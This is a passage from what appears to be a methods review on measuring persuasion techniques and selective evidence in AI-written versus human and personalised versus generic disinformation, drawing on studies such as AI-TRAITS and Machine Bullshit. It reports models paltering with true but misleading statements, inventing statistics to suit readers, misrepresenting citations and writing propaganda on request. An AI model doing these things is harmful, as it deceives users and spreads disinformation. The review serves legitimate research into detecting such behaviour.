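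Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. Suppose flag waving rises from 20% of sentences in the generic texts to 30% in the personalised ones, but takes a subtler form, such as a reference to a local custom, so the classifier's recall falls from 60% to 40%. With a false alarm rate of 5% in both versions, the measured rates are 16% and 15.5%. The researchers would report no change, although the technique had become 50% more common. Errors that are equal in both versions shrink a true difference but do not create or reverse one. With a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a rise of 10 percentage points is measured as 5.5.

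The correction adjusts the classifier's count to match what the coders would have found, so it keeps any mistakes the coders make. Coders who label every "our community" as flag waving, for example, would confirm the classifier's mistake. Researchers can reduce this risk by having two people code each sentence independently, without telling them whether it comes from the personalised or the generic version. The version is hard to hide, however, because a sentence addressed to the growers of Eastmere is obviously personalised.

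## Measuring selective evidence

Correcting a classifier's errors depends on coders who can recognise the technique. Coders usually can't recognise selective evidence from the text alone, as in the sentence about three Eastmere gardens with sour tomatoes, because the writer has left the other evidence out. A second coder or a larger sample of sentences would not help. Measuring selective evidence requires finding out what evidence exists and comparing the text with it.

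### Judging from the text alone

Some researchers have tried to measure selective evidence without that comparison. In *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation*, Zanartu, Cook and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to sort misleading claims about climate change into 12 kinds of faulty argument. Its F1 score was 0.77 for cherry-picking, another name for selective evidence, and 0.53 for a closely related category, ignoring relevant evidence when drawing a conclusion. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, given only the category names, scored 0.13 and 0.35 for cherry-picking.

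The score of 0.77 does not show that the text alone is enough to detect cherry-picking. All 256 test texts belonged to one of the 12 categories, so the model had to distinguish cherry-picking from techniques such as personal attacks, but never a one-sided summary from a fair one. It may also have learned which climate arguments usually rest on cherry-picked data, such as those that mention a cold winter, which would not help it assess a text about tomatoes.

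People who see only the text disagree widely about whether it is paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had ten people judge each of 30 chatbot replies for paltering, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11). The raters saw only the conversation, although in some scenarios the chatbot had information that the user lacked. An LLM judge matched the majority verdict on 70% of the replies (a kappa of 0.39). In a second study, participants read the LLM's reasoning first and then agreed with its verdict 92% of the time, but Liang and colleagues warn that the reasoning probably swayed them.

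Language models have a similar difficulty. *RCMN* (2026) tested how well models understand misleading messages. They could often infer a message's likely interpretation and emotional effect from the claim and some context, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when it did so by omitting information.

### Checking each claim

Suppose ten studies have tested whether wind chimes turn tomatoes sour. Three found that they do, and seven found no effect. A text cites only those three and reports each accurately.

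A claim-by-claim fact-checker looks up each statement in the text and reports the share that is true. All three statements match their sources, so the text scores 100%. The fact-checker could also test the general claim that chimes sour tomatoes by consulting all ten studies. But the writer doesn't have to state that claim, because most readers who have just read about three studies will infer it.

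*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a limit of those methods in handling selective evidence. They test whether a claim follows from its premises, which depends on its meaning, but whether the claim misleads depends on what readers infer from it. A check that splits a text into small claims can therefore find each one true and miss what the whole text implies.

Claim-by-claim checking catches false statements and misreported findings, and Hackenburg and colleagues could use it on chatbots' claims in a persuasion experiment with 76,977 people. It is less informative when a model is limited to true statements, a constraint that Costello and colleagues tested, because the model can still select which ones to use.

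Professional fact-checkers take omissions into account. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) reproduces the rating scale of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. "Half true" covers statements that are partially accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context, and "mostly false" covers those with an element of truth that ignore critical facts. With these ratings, fact-checkers can mark selective evidence that a true-or-false verdict would miss. However, the ratings don't separate omission from error, so a rise in "half true" ratings among personalised texts could come from either.

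### Counting sources and checking statistics

An easier measure is to count the sources a text cites and record how specific they are. A named study with a date and a figure is more specific than "studies show" because it gives the reader something to look up. This measure detects empty appeals to authority, and a coder can apply it from the text alone. However, it can score selective text higher than honest text. It credits the one-sided text about wind chimes with three specific sources but gives no credit to an honest sentence such as "most of the research has found no effect".

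Checking a statistic means confirming that its source exists, that the source contains the figure and that the figure means what the text claims. These checks matter especially for personalised texts because a model can invent numbers to suit the reader, as the models in *Tailored Truths* (2025) did. The checks don't work for invented personal anecdotes, which nobody can look up. In *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a forum game in which some players had to spread falsehoods with a chatbot's help. The players made up anecdotes as well as statistics.

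Software can check claims very accurately when the records are complete. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. But a claim that cites a company's one good quarter in a bad year would pass such a check, because the figure is genuine.

### True stories about vaccines

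The best-known evidence that accurate content can do harm on a large scale concerns COVID-19 vaccines. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) tested how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated, in experiments on 18,725 people. Other members of the public rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The researchers then used these results and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that Facebook users saw in the first three months of 2021.

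Researchers estimated that links flagged as false by fact-checkers lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per American user. Unflagged links that raised doubts about the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news article about the research published by a centre for infectious disease policy, gives the example of an unflagged *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it. The headline was accurate but left out how many people of the doctor's age would have died in any two weeks without a vaccine.

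The 46-fold difference came almost entirely from the number of views. Flagged links had 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, and they did more damage per view than the unflagged ones. The study therefore does not show that a true but selective story persuades better than a false one. Unflagged links could also include false stories that fact-checkers never examined. The totals are predictions of people's intentions, based on headlines.

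In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers tagged the tactics used by human and AI persuaders. Statements that were technically true but misleading were less common than outright false ones. After adjusting for other tactics, the misleading statements were associated with 1.58 times the odds of success, but in another analysis only flattery predicted success. The researchers note that these associations may not be causal.

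Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop, where they knew every feature of every product and could measure how good each customer's choice was. After they trained a chatbot on human feedback, paltering was linked to a larger loss for customers than unsupported claims (0.89 against 0.53 on the study's scale). An LLM judge decided which replies contained paltering, so the exact figures depend on a label that people find hard to agree on.

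### Comparing a text with a pool of evidence

The shop had a complete list of facts to compare with the chatbot's statements. In the wind chime example, supporting studies make up 100% of the evidence in the text but only 30% of the pool of ten studies, a gap of 70 percentage points. A writer who picked three of the ten studies at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of picking the three supporting ones.

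The same gap is much weaker evidence of selective citation when a text cites fewer studies. A text that cites a single supporting study also has a supporting share of 100%, but choosing one study at random would produce that result 30% of the time. Researchers therefore need many texts, or texts with several citations each. A text that cites nothing has no supporting share, so they should report how many texts cite nothing.

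*A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) describes a real case much like this one. By 1968, four randomised trials had tested whether changing the fat in the diet helped people who already had heart disease. The Oslo trial supported the idea and the other three did not. Leng found 62 review articles from 1969 to 1984 that cited at least one of the trials, and sorted them by what they concluded from the trial evidence. Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 cited only the Oslo trial.

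Leng also calculated how much of the available evidence each group used:

share used = citations made ÷ (number of reviews × number of trials)

The supportive reviews made 37 of a possible 112 citations (28 × 4), or 33%. The table shows this percentage alongside the share of each group's citations that went to the Oslo trial, calculated from Leng's counts.

| Reviews | Number | Citations to the supportive trial | Share of evidence used |
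|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 76% | 33% |
| Neutral | 17 | 37% | 68% |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 32% | 56% |

The Oslo trial made up 25% of the pool, so even the unsupportive reviews cited it more than its share. It was the only trial with statistically significant results, and trials with such results tend to be cited more often. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found a related pattern in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, where publications were 1.5 times as likely to be cited if they reported harm. A gap between text and pool is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. Comparing groups of texts is more informative, so it is worth measuring generic texts alongside personalised ones.

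A pool comparison also doesn't show why evidence was omitted. Leng could not tell whether reviewers chose evidence to fit their opinions or formed opinions from the little evidence they knew. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher recalls citing three twin studies in talks for a year or two but forgetting a fourth with very different results, despite having worked with the people who ran it.

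The hardest part is deciding what belongs in the pool. Leng's search returned 244 publications, of which 19 looked relevant and four met the rules for inclusion. One of the excluded studies was widely cited at the time but was not a randomised trial. Different rules would have given a different supporting share. The quality of the studies also matters. If the seven studies that found no effect of wind chimes were badly run, a careful writer might have good reason to rely on the other three. For many false stories, the pool contains no supporting evidence, so texts that cite support must have invented or misreported it and need fact-checking instead.

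#### Automatic detection in news

For news events, other outlets' reports can serve as the pool of available evidence. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, gathered articles from 41 outlets on 82 controversial events, split them into sentences and grouped similar ones. Annotators read a report from a relatively neutral source, such as Reuters, and rated how important each group of sentences was to the event. The researchers then trained models to predict these ratings. If a sentence is important and an article contains nothing similar, the system counts it as an omission.

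A model given only the sentence was right 62% of the time, about what it would have scored by labelling every example "very important". Its accuracy rose to 85% when it was also given 100 words from a neutral article for comparison. The 3,346 examples were split between training and testing, and the best model had an F1 of 0.887.

That F1 measures how well the model judges importance. Jaradat and colleagues tested the complete system indirectly, by running it on 2,453 other events and comparing each outlet's average number of omissions with published ratings of its political bias. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.32, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These results offer little evidence that the system works, though they don't prove that it fails, because bias ratings cover much more than omission. The system also doesn't account for which side a missing sentence would have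 helped, so a short article that omits important facts on both sides can look as selective as a partisan one.

Later systems try to describe the missing information. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares an article with related coverage and has a language model infer what the writer omitted and why. The researchers used 500 English and 500 Chinese articles to derive eight types of omission, including missing background, comparisons and viewpoints. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a model write the missing fact as a sentence, which a person could check. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares news previews with the full story and attributes 67% of the misleading ones to missing background or conditions. Adding that information was often enough to correct the preview.

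### Which studies does each version cite?

Researchers can use the same pool of studies to assess personalised and generic texts on the same claim. For example, a pool might contain three studies that support the claim, labelled A to C, and seven others, labelled D to J. A model might then write one version for no particular audience and one for the traditional gardeners of Eastmere.

| | Supporting studies | Contrary studies | Supporting share |
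|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | A, B, C | D to J | 30% |
| Generic text | A, B | D, E | 50% |
| Personalised text | A, B, C | none | 100% |

Both versions favour the claim, the personalised one by 50 points more. Both would score 100% on a fact-check if they described every study correctly. A source count would put the generic text ahead, four to three, without showing why.

Two versions of a text can also have the same supporting share but cite different studies. For example, a version for students might cite studies A and B, and a version for pensioners B and C. If all three support the claim, both versions have a share of 100%. Researchers should therefore record how often each study appears in each version. They also need many texts per version, because a model asked twice for the same generic text may cite different studies. Some choices will be reasonable, such as citing a study of greenhouse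 tomatoes for people who grow them in greenhouses.

Coders should record how the text presents each study, as well as which studies appear and what they found, because a model may misdescribe them. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) tested how six language models filled in citation sentences in scientific papers. Where the human author had cited a work to disagree with it, the models wrote a supporting citation in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. The opposite change happened in only 3.6% to 7.6%. If the generic text in the table presented study D as support for the claim, a reader would see three supporting studies out of four.

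No published study appears to have compared selective evidence in personalised and generic AI texts. *Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation, and Disinformation* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the AI-TRAITS collection, compared persuasion techniques, named people and places, and word categories. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) held the position on climate policy fixed and measured word choice, style and persuasive framing in messages for different ages and genders. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) comes closer because it tests whether models give the same facts to different demographic groups. Its consistency score can show that the facts differ, but a researcher would need a pool of facts sorted by the side they support to see which conclusion the differences favour.

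*JANUS* (2026) examines how models with a goal distort a given set of facts. GPT-5.5 drafted the facts for each scenario, and the researchers reviewed them and replaced some. Because the facts are known before the model being tested writes its text, the same design would suit a comparison in which only the audience changes.

There is also one indirect sign that the audience might matter. When Liang and colleagues added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political prompts, the LLM judge labelled 19% of Llama 3.3's answers as paltering, up from 0%. But a political viewpoint is only part of a persona, and the judge could not check what the answers left out because it had no list of the evidence the model could have used.

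## AI-written and human-written propaganda compared

To measure what a persona adds to a text, researchers need to know which techniques models use when the prompt doesn't describe an audience. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare models with human propagandists. In most of them, researchers asked models for propaganda, or for a text more persuasive than a human one, so the results partly show how models respond to such requests.

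### Three models asked for propaganda

Jose and colleagues took 1,000 news articles, 553 of them propaganda, and used a small OpenAI model to reduce each to a thesis statement (one was about Saudi plans to cut oil production). GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 then wrote articles from the statements, using one prompt that asked for propaganda and another that asked for neutral news. Several other models refused the propaganda prompt, so the results cover only models that complied.

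To count techniques, Jose and colleagues trained six classifiers on the 2019 news corpus, each of which decides whether a sentence contains a particular common technique. The average F1 was 0.82, far above the 0.23 that Da San Martino and colleagues had reached on that corpus, but classifying sentences was an easier task. When Jose and colleagues tried to find the exact phrases, their F1 was only 0.30. They counted a technique only when the classifier gave it a probability of at least 90%.

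A separate classifier for whole articles labelled 99% of the propaganda by GPT-4o and Mistral as propaganda, and 77% of Llama's. The table shows how often the models used each technique per article, compared with human writers of propaganda and of ordinary news. "No clear difference" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Technique | Models asked for propaganda | Models asked for neutral news |
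|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | All three more than humans | All three less |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | All three more | All three less |
| Flag waving | All three more (GPT-4o about 3 times as much) | Llama and Mistral more; GPT-4o no clear difference |
| Appeal to fear | GPT-4o about 4 times as much, Mistral about twice; Llama no clear difference | No clear difference |
| Name calling | Llama about a third as much, Mistral about half; GPT-4o no clear difference | All three less |

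The models used more loaded language and exaggeration than humans under one prompt and less under the other, so their use of both techniques seems to depend on the prompt. The propaganda prompt included instructions to take an extreme, one-sided stance, make bold claims and use an urgent tone. A model could hardly follow these instructions without loaded language and exaggeration, and the human writers had not received them. The prompt also included an instruction to use evidence selectively, which none of the six classifiers measures.

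A difference from human writing is a better sign of a model's own tendency if it appears under both prompts. Llama and Mistral used less name calling and more flag waving than humans in both propaganda and neutral news. GPT-4o used about as much name calling as human propagandists, so not all models avoid insults. All three models have stronger successors, which may write differently.

These results are less reliable than the size of the project suggests. The test statistics imply that most of these comparisons used roughly 100 articles per group. Jose and colleagues also report no adjustment for length, so a model could score higher just by writing longer articles.

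### Mistakes that could produce the same pattern

Three annotators checked the classifiers on 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the classifiers' labels. The researchers compared counts per article with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which treats counts of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than counts of 0 and 3. For loaded language, the classifier agreed with the annotators (0.70 to 0.75) about as well as they agreed with one another. For doubt, the classifier's agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. It mostly flagged questions, and Jose and colleagues dropped doubt from the analysis.

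Little in the earlier test on human-written news suggested this. Doubt had an F1 of 0.76 there, only slightly below exaggeration at 0.78. Flag waving had the highest F1, 0.92, but on Llama's articles the classifier's kappa with the annotators for this technique was only 0.40 to 0.49, while the annotators reached 0.62 and 0.72 with one another. F1 and kappa are not directly comparable, but the change in ranking suggests that a classifier's accuracy on human-written news is a poor guide to its accuracy on generated text.

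The check also put all counts of four or more into one group. In a later test, Llama's propaganda averaged 24.1 occurrences per article across the five remaining techniques, or nearly five per technique. The kappa figures therefore do not measure how accurately the classifiers count in articles where the techniques occur most often. The annotators did not check any articles by GPT-4o or Mistral.

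The classifiers' false alarms over phrases such as "our community" and over quoted insults could also distort the comparison with humans. For example, the flag-waving classifier flagged a sentence by someone who was thankful to be safe and praying for "our state" after an earthquake. If models write "our" more often than people do, such errors would make the models appear to use more flag waving.

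Mislabelled quotations may be more common in human articles, because reporters have real people to quote and a model working from a one-sentence thesis does not. This would make the models appear to avoid name calling. Both errors could push the results in the direction the study found, and measuring by how much would require checking human and generated articles side by side.

Other errors could affect either group. The classifier for loaded language flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing", and the one for appeals to fear did not reliably distinguish alarmist writing from factual reports about earthquakes.

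### Why the topics must match

The human and generated propaganda may also have been about different stories. Jose and colleagues had Llama write propaganda from the theses of ordinary articles, and neutral news from the theses of propaganda articles, for a later experiment on training it to avoid propaganda. They probably divided the theses the same way in the main comparison. The whole-article classifier mislabelled 80 of Llama's 553 neutral articles there, and 553 is also the number of propaganda theses. If so, Llama's propaganda was about the stories in the ordinary articles, while the human propaganda was about other stories.

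That could matter a great deal, because other appeals besides fear and patriotism also depend on the subject. Leite and colleagues found that the odds of an appeal to authority were 11 times as high for climate change as for the average of their other three subjects. For the Russo-Ukrainian war, the odds of an appeal to hypocrisy were 19 times as high. Even loaded language, which is common everywhere, made up 11% of the labels for climate change and more than 20% for each of the other subjects.

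The persuasion techniques in a text can depend largely on its subject. Climate disinformation often cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or NASA, which makes appeals to authority likely. Of the sentences about the war that the classifier labelled as guilt by association, 28% contained the word "Nazi". A model that writes about the war will probably use such material, whatever techniques it tends to use on other topics.

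This can create a false difference between human and AI writers. Suppose people and models both use loaded language in 10% of sentences about climate change and 20% of sentences about the war. If 80% of the human sentences are about climate change and 80% of the models' sentences are about the war, the overall rates are 12% for people and 18% for models. The models appear to use 50% more loaded language, although they use it at the same rate as people on each subject.

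Leite and colleagues' odds ratios probably reflect differences between datasets as well as between subjects. They took the texts for each subject from a different dataset, ranging from 254 sentences on climate change to 10,240 on the war. The war sentences were also the longest on average, which leaves more room for techniques, and many were translated into English. Researchers who compare human and generated texts therefore need to match the kind of text as well as the subject.

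### Five chatbots rewrite the same articles

One way to match both is to have a model rewrite a human text. In *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues gave 19 human-written propaganda articles to five chatbots: ChatGPT and Grok from the United States, DeepSeek from China, Le Chat from France and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. The articles predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and fact-checkers had rated them half true or mixed. The researchers chose articles that promoted one side and had a largely true central claim. They asked each chatbot to make the articles more persuasive while keeping their topic, style and bias.

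One of the researchers coded all 114 texts by hand, using a slightly adjusted version of the 23-technique list. The coder marked nothing inside direct quotations. This avoids the mistake that Jose and colleagues' name-calling classifier made, but it also leaves out attacks a writer makes by choosing a damaging quotation.

On average, texts from all five chatbots used persuasion techniques more often than the human originals. The clearest increase was in loaded language, which was overwhelmingly negative. Appeals to authority and to fear or prejudice also became more common. The overall increase was largest for Grok and DeepSeek and smallest for Le Chat and Falcon. But the chatbots' texts had less variety, because these common techniques tended to replace rarer ones such as name calling. The AI texts would therefore look more manipulative than the originals in a count of all occurrences, but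 could look less manipulative in a count of distinct techniques.

Length does not seem to explain the increase, since the originals averaged 465 words and the chatbots' versions about 442. A more likely explanation is that the researchers asked the chatbots for a stronger and more persuasive tone. They did not ask any human writers to strengthen the same articles, so the study does not show that chatbots go further than people would. It is more informative about which techniques the chatbots chose when asked to strengthen a text.

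The two studies partly agree on that question. Jose and colleagues used classifiers and Alvestad and colleagues used a human coder, but both found more loaded language, more appeals to fear from most or all of the models, and some reduction in name calling. Both studies asked the models for a forceful tone, so the agreement may not extend to milder requests.

The rewritten texts are not quite generic either, because the prompt asked each chatbot to make the message resonate with the original article's apparent audience, without describing that audience. The chatbots may have inferred from an article that its readers were, for example, conservative Americans, and written for them. Researchers comparing personalised and generic texts should therefore avoid giving the model a source article with an obvious readership.

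Alvestad and colleagues presented these findings as preliminary at a workshop in Budapest in November 2025. They gave no counts for individual techniques and planned to have a second coder check the labels. No fuller publication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### The claim that AI texts seem more credible

The study belongs to NxtGenFake, a Norwegian research project that runs until 2029. The project has also publicised a finding, reported by Jære in *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, that Americans who did not know the source of the texts rated AI-generated disinformation as more credible and more informative than human-written disinformation. Significantly more of them would also have chosen to keep reading the AI texts.

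The published evidence for this claim is limited. Neither Jære's article nor the University of Oslo's *AI makes fake news more credible* gives the number of participants, the size of the differences or the texts that people read, and neither names a paper with these details. The choice of texts matters because, if the researchers used the chatbots' rewritten articles, the result would apply to texts meant to improve on the human versions.

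The AI texts did not score highly on emotional appeal, which surprised Silje Susanne Alvestad, the linguist on the project. This is hard to reconcile with the coding, which showed that the chatbots had used more loaded language and appeals to fear, both of which are supposed to arouse emotion. The raters may have read different texts from the ones that were coded. Readers may also react less to emotional vocabulary than the labels imply, especially when a text otherwise resembles ordinary news.

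Jære describes two patterns that could contribute to that resemblance. The models tend to appeal to authority in generic terms, using phrases such as "experts believe" instead of naming a source. Their articles also often end with an appeal to values, such as greater fairness or public trust. A reader may take both patterns for conventions of news writing.

A study of real propaganda did not find a similar advantage. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a site with ties to Russia that had started using AI. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, 880 American adults read articles from before or after the change, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement with the articles or in the site's credibility. Both results can be right, because the site's operators had different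 aims and methods from researchers who ask a chatbot for a more persuasive version.

### Assigned techniques and chosen ones

Counting techniques can show which ones a model tends to use only if the prompts leave the technique open. In Kao and colleagues' attacks on press releases, each prompt assigned one of 23 techniques, so the total of exactly 5,832 texts for every technique reflects the study's design. The researchers also report no check that the texts contain the assigned techniques, so a text labelled "red herring" may contain no red herring and several cases of loaded language.

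The models had some choice about which values to appeal to, which Kao and colleagues measured with a moral-foundations word list. Of the moral words in GPT-4's attacks, 32% were about care, 26% about loyalty and 26% about authority. For Gemma 2, a Google model, 42% were about care, while for Llama 3.1, 32% were about loyalty and 31% about care. All three models attacked the same press releases with the same techniques, so neither topic nor assigned technique can explain these differences.

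The high share of care words overall is less informative. Most of the press releases were about defence, and an attack on them is likely to mention protection, which the researchers treat as part of care. Without human-written attacks on the same releases, nobody can tell whether the high share comes from the models or from the subject.

The word counts also match the techniques poorly. In all three models' flag-waving texts, words about care were more common than words about loyalty (54% to 22% for Gemma 2), even though flag waving appeals to group pride. The texts with the largest share of loyalty words were the appeals to time, which urge readers to act now. Kao and colleagues attribute this to tradition and historical continuity, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with a call for immediate action. A study of personalised texts that relied on loyalty words to find identity framing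 could miss it in some texts and wrongly detect it in others.

### Open and subtle persuasion

If the instruction matters this much, researchers can learn more by varying it. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* does so with a dataset called Persuaficial. Its English part starts from 1,500 persuasive texts by people, taken equally from news articles, posts by diplomats and officials, and a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's minds. Four models produced four versions of each text:

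- a paraphrase that kept the persuasion at the same level;
- a version with subtler persuasion;
- a version with stronger persuasion;
- a new text written freely from a one-sentence summary.

Four prompted models then judged whether texts were persuasive. Their average F1 was 0.67% lower on the paraphrases than on the human originals, 20.42% lower on the subtle versions, 5.33% higher on the strengthened versions and 9.75% higher on the freely written ones. The pattern was similar in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

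The size of the drop depended strongly on which model judged the texts. On the English news texts, GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 fell from 0.74 for the originals to 0.40 for the subtle versions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Researchers who used GPT-4.1 Mini could conclude that the subtle texts contained little persuasion, although a different judge would still have found much of it.

Human annotators judged that the subtle versions were still persuasive. Two annotators checked 400 generated English texts from the dataset, and both accepted nearly 98% of them as persuasive and faithful to the instruction.

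#### Persuasion or machine style?

The researchers also compared the English texts on 196 features of grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. They measured each difference with Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between a generated text and its human original, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The generated texts generally had more varied vocabulary and less repetition. They also had a smaller share of function words, such as articles and prepositions.

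These differences seem to come in large part from how the model writes in general, rather than from its attempts to persuade. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the share of distinct content words rose by a d of 1.41 in freely written texts and 1.18 in strengthened ones, but also by 0.82 in paraphrases, where the model was supposed to leave the persuasion unchanged. The researchers did not try to separate general style from persuasion. Anyone comparing human and AI propaganda without a baseline for the model's ordinary style could mistake that style for a persuasion technique.

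Other features changed with the instruction. The models used more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best", when strengthening a text. When making it subtler, they used "might" and plain statements more often. When writing freely, they used many more imperatives (d = 1.25 for Gemma 3), and Llama 3.3 also used "our" more than the human authors did (d = 0.60). This kind of wording led Jose and colleagues' classifier to detect flag waving where there was none.

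Asking a model to personalise a text could have similar side effects. A model asked to address worried parents might adopt a gentler tone, with more hedges and fewer insults. A classifier or LLM judge would then probably miss more of the persuasion techniques in the personalised version, so the count could fall even if that version used just as many. Researchers could reduce this risk by specifying the same level of persuasion in both prompts.

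## Personalised and generic versions of the same false stories

The largest direct comparison of personalised and generic disinformation uses AI-TRAITS, a collection of about 1.6 million texts. In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) had eight language models write the same false stories with and without a persona. The personalised texts contained an average of 4.28 distinct persuasion techniques, 42% more than the average of 3.01 in the generic texts. However, the two sets also differed in ways other than their audience, and some of those differences could account for part of the increase.

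Leite and colleagues posted the paper on 14 October 2025 and revised it two weeks later. The first version was marked for submission to the publisher Elsevier, but no journal version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Building the collection

The 324 false stories came from collections of fact-checked claims, including PolitiFact's, which three earlier studies had turned into prompts. Each prompt gave the model a headline, a description or both. Some stories appeared in more than one prompt, so there were 432 prompts.

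For the generic texts, the researchers added only an instruction to write in English, Russian, Portuguese or Hindi. For the personalised texts, they added a persona with a country, a generation and a political orientation. They used every combination of six countries, five generations from Baby Boomers to Generation Alpha, and five orientations from far left to far right, which gave 150 personas. The country determined the language, so the texts for India were in Hindi and those for Russia and Ukraine were in Russian.

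Leite and colleagues ran every prompt three times on each model, which produced 1,555,200 personalised texts and 41,472 generic ones. Three of the models were commercial systems (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2), and the other five were small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Vicuna families. They chose the most recent models available in December 2024, and all the main developers have since released much stronger ones.

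Some of the combinations are odd. Generation Alpha consists of people born since 2013, so a fifth of the personalised texts address children aged 12 or younger, some of them labelled far-right or far-left. Some of the stories also mention the actor Denzel Washington or the National Rifle Association, which a model would struggle to make relevant to pensioners in India.

### Technique counts by audience

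To find techniques, Leite and colleagues used the classifier built by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, whose accuracy in Portuguese and Hindi is unknown. They accepted a label only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 80%. They also dropped every technique for which its precision had been 60% or lower in the official tests. That left 11 of the 23:

- loaded language, name calling, and exaggeration or minimisation;
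- appeals to authority, to values, and to fear or prejudice;
- flag waving and slogans;
- doubt and guilt by association;
- consequential oversimplification.

The table shows the average number of distinct techniques per text for each audience, and how far it exceeded the generic average of 3.01.

| Audience | Distinct techniques | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.76 | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 3.94 | 31% |
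| Russia | 3.79 | 26% |
| Ukraine | 3.74 | 24% |
| Brazil | 5.01 | 66% |
| India | 5.52 | 83% |
| Baby Boomers | 4.36 | 45% |
| Generation X | 4.17 | 39% |
| Millennials | 4.25 | 41% |
| Generation Z | 4.31 | 43% |
| Generation Alpha | 4.25 | 41% |
| Far left | 4.44 | 48% |
| Left | 4.22 | 40% |
| Centrist | 3.93 | 31% |
| Right | 4.26 | 42% |
| Far right | 4.51 | 50% |

Every persona had a country, a generation and an orientation. The table sorts the same texts by each of these in turn, so its rows are not separate experiments. A text for a far-left Brazilian Millennial, for example, counts towards three of the averages.

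The paper gives no figures for individual techniques, so it does not show whether the personalised texts used more emotional appeals or more identity framing. The 11 labels include flag waving and appeals to values, the two that a persona seems most likely to increase. If generic texts rarely used either, adding both to about two-thirds of the personalised texts would produce the whole increase of 1.27. The increase could equally come from slogans and fear.

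The 11 techniques do not include selective use of evidence or the three techniques of distraction (straw man, red herring and whataboutism). The comparison therefore mainly covers techniques that a reader can recognise in a single sentence. A persona could make a text more or less selective in its use of evidence without changing the count.

### Names and vocabulary

The personalised texts also mentioned more people, places and organisations. The average rose roughly 35%, from 1.51 to 2.05 per text, and place names increased most. Even the generic texts often contained local references, probably because the instruction to write in Hindi or Portuguese implied a country.

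Leite and colleagues also analysed the English texts with the word-counting program LIWC. They reported the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between the personalised and generic averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much texts within the same set vary. For words of affiliation, such as "we", "family" and "community", they found a d of 0.64. That value would result if, for example, these words made up 3% of the average generic text and 4.6% of the average personalised one, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points (1.6 ÷ 2.5 = 0.64).

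A d of 0.64 leaves a lot of overlap. If both sets follow a bell curve, a personalised text picked at random has a larger share of affiliation words than a generic one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The largest differences for all English personas together were these:

| Category | Examples | d |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | we, our, community | 0.64 |
| Allure | beautiful, best, perfect | 0.57 |
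| Memory | remember, nostalgia | 0.51 |
| Ethnicity | American, British, Christian | 0.50 |
| Present focus | today, now | 0.46 |
| Social referents | citizen, teacher, conservative | 0.43 |
| All-or-none | always, never, everyone | 0.42 |
| Netspeak | lol, omg | 0.36 |
| Positive tone | good, love, kind | 0.34 |
| Discrepancies | should, would, could | 0.26 |

All ten differences were statistically significant, but that means little with so many texts. The English comparison had about 10,000 generic texts and up to half a million personalised ones. If the texts were independent, a d of 0.02 would have been significant.

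Some differences between personalised and generic texts were much larger for particular audiences. For memory words, d was 0.87 for Generation X and 1.02 for Baby Boomers, which means that a random text for Boomers has more memory words than a random generic text about 76% of the time. For netspeak, d was 0.73 for Generation Z. The difference in ethnicity words was largest for British personas (0.73), and the difference in affiliation words was largest for the far right (0.77).

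The published results list only the five largest categories for each persona, so some contrasts between personas may be smaller than they look. Leite and colleagues describe moral language as distinctive of texts for the far left, where it ranked fifth (d = 0.46). The fifth category for the left had a d of 0.39, so moral language could have scored just below that for the left without being listed.

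The word counts suggest more group language and more warmth, which the technique labels capture poorly. LIWC also measures anger and anxiety, but neither is among the ten largest differences. Because LIWC only counts words, it cannot show whether a phrase such as "our community" is used as a reason to believe the false story.

### What the personalisation instruction asked for

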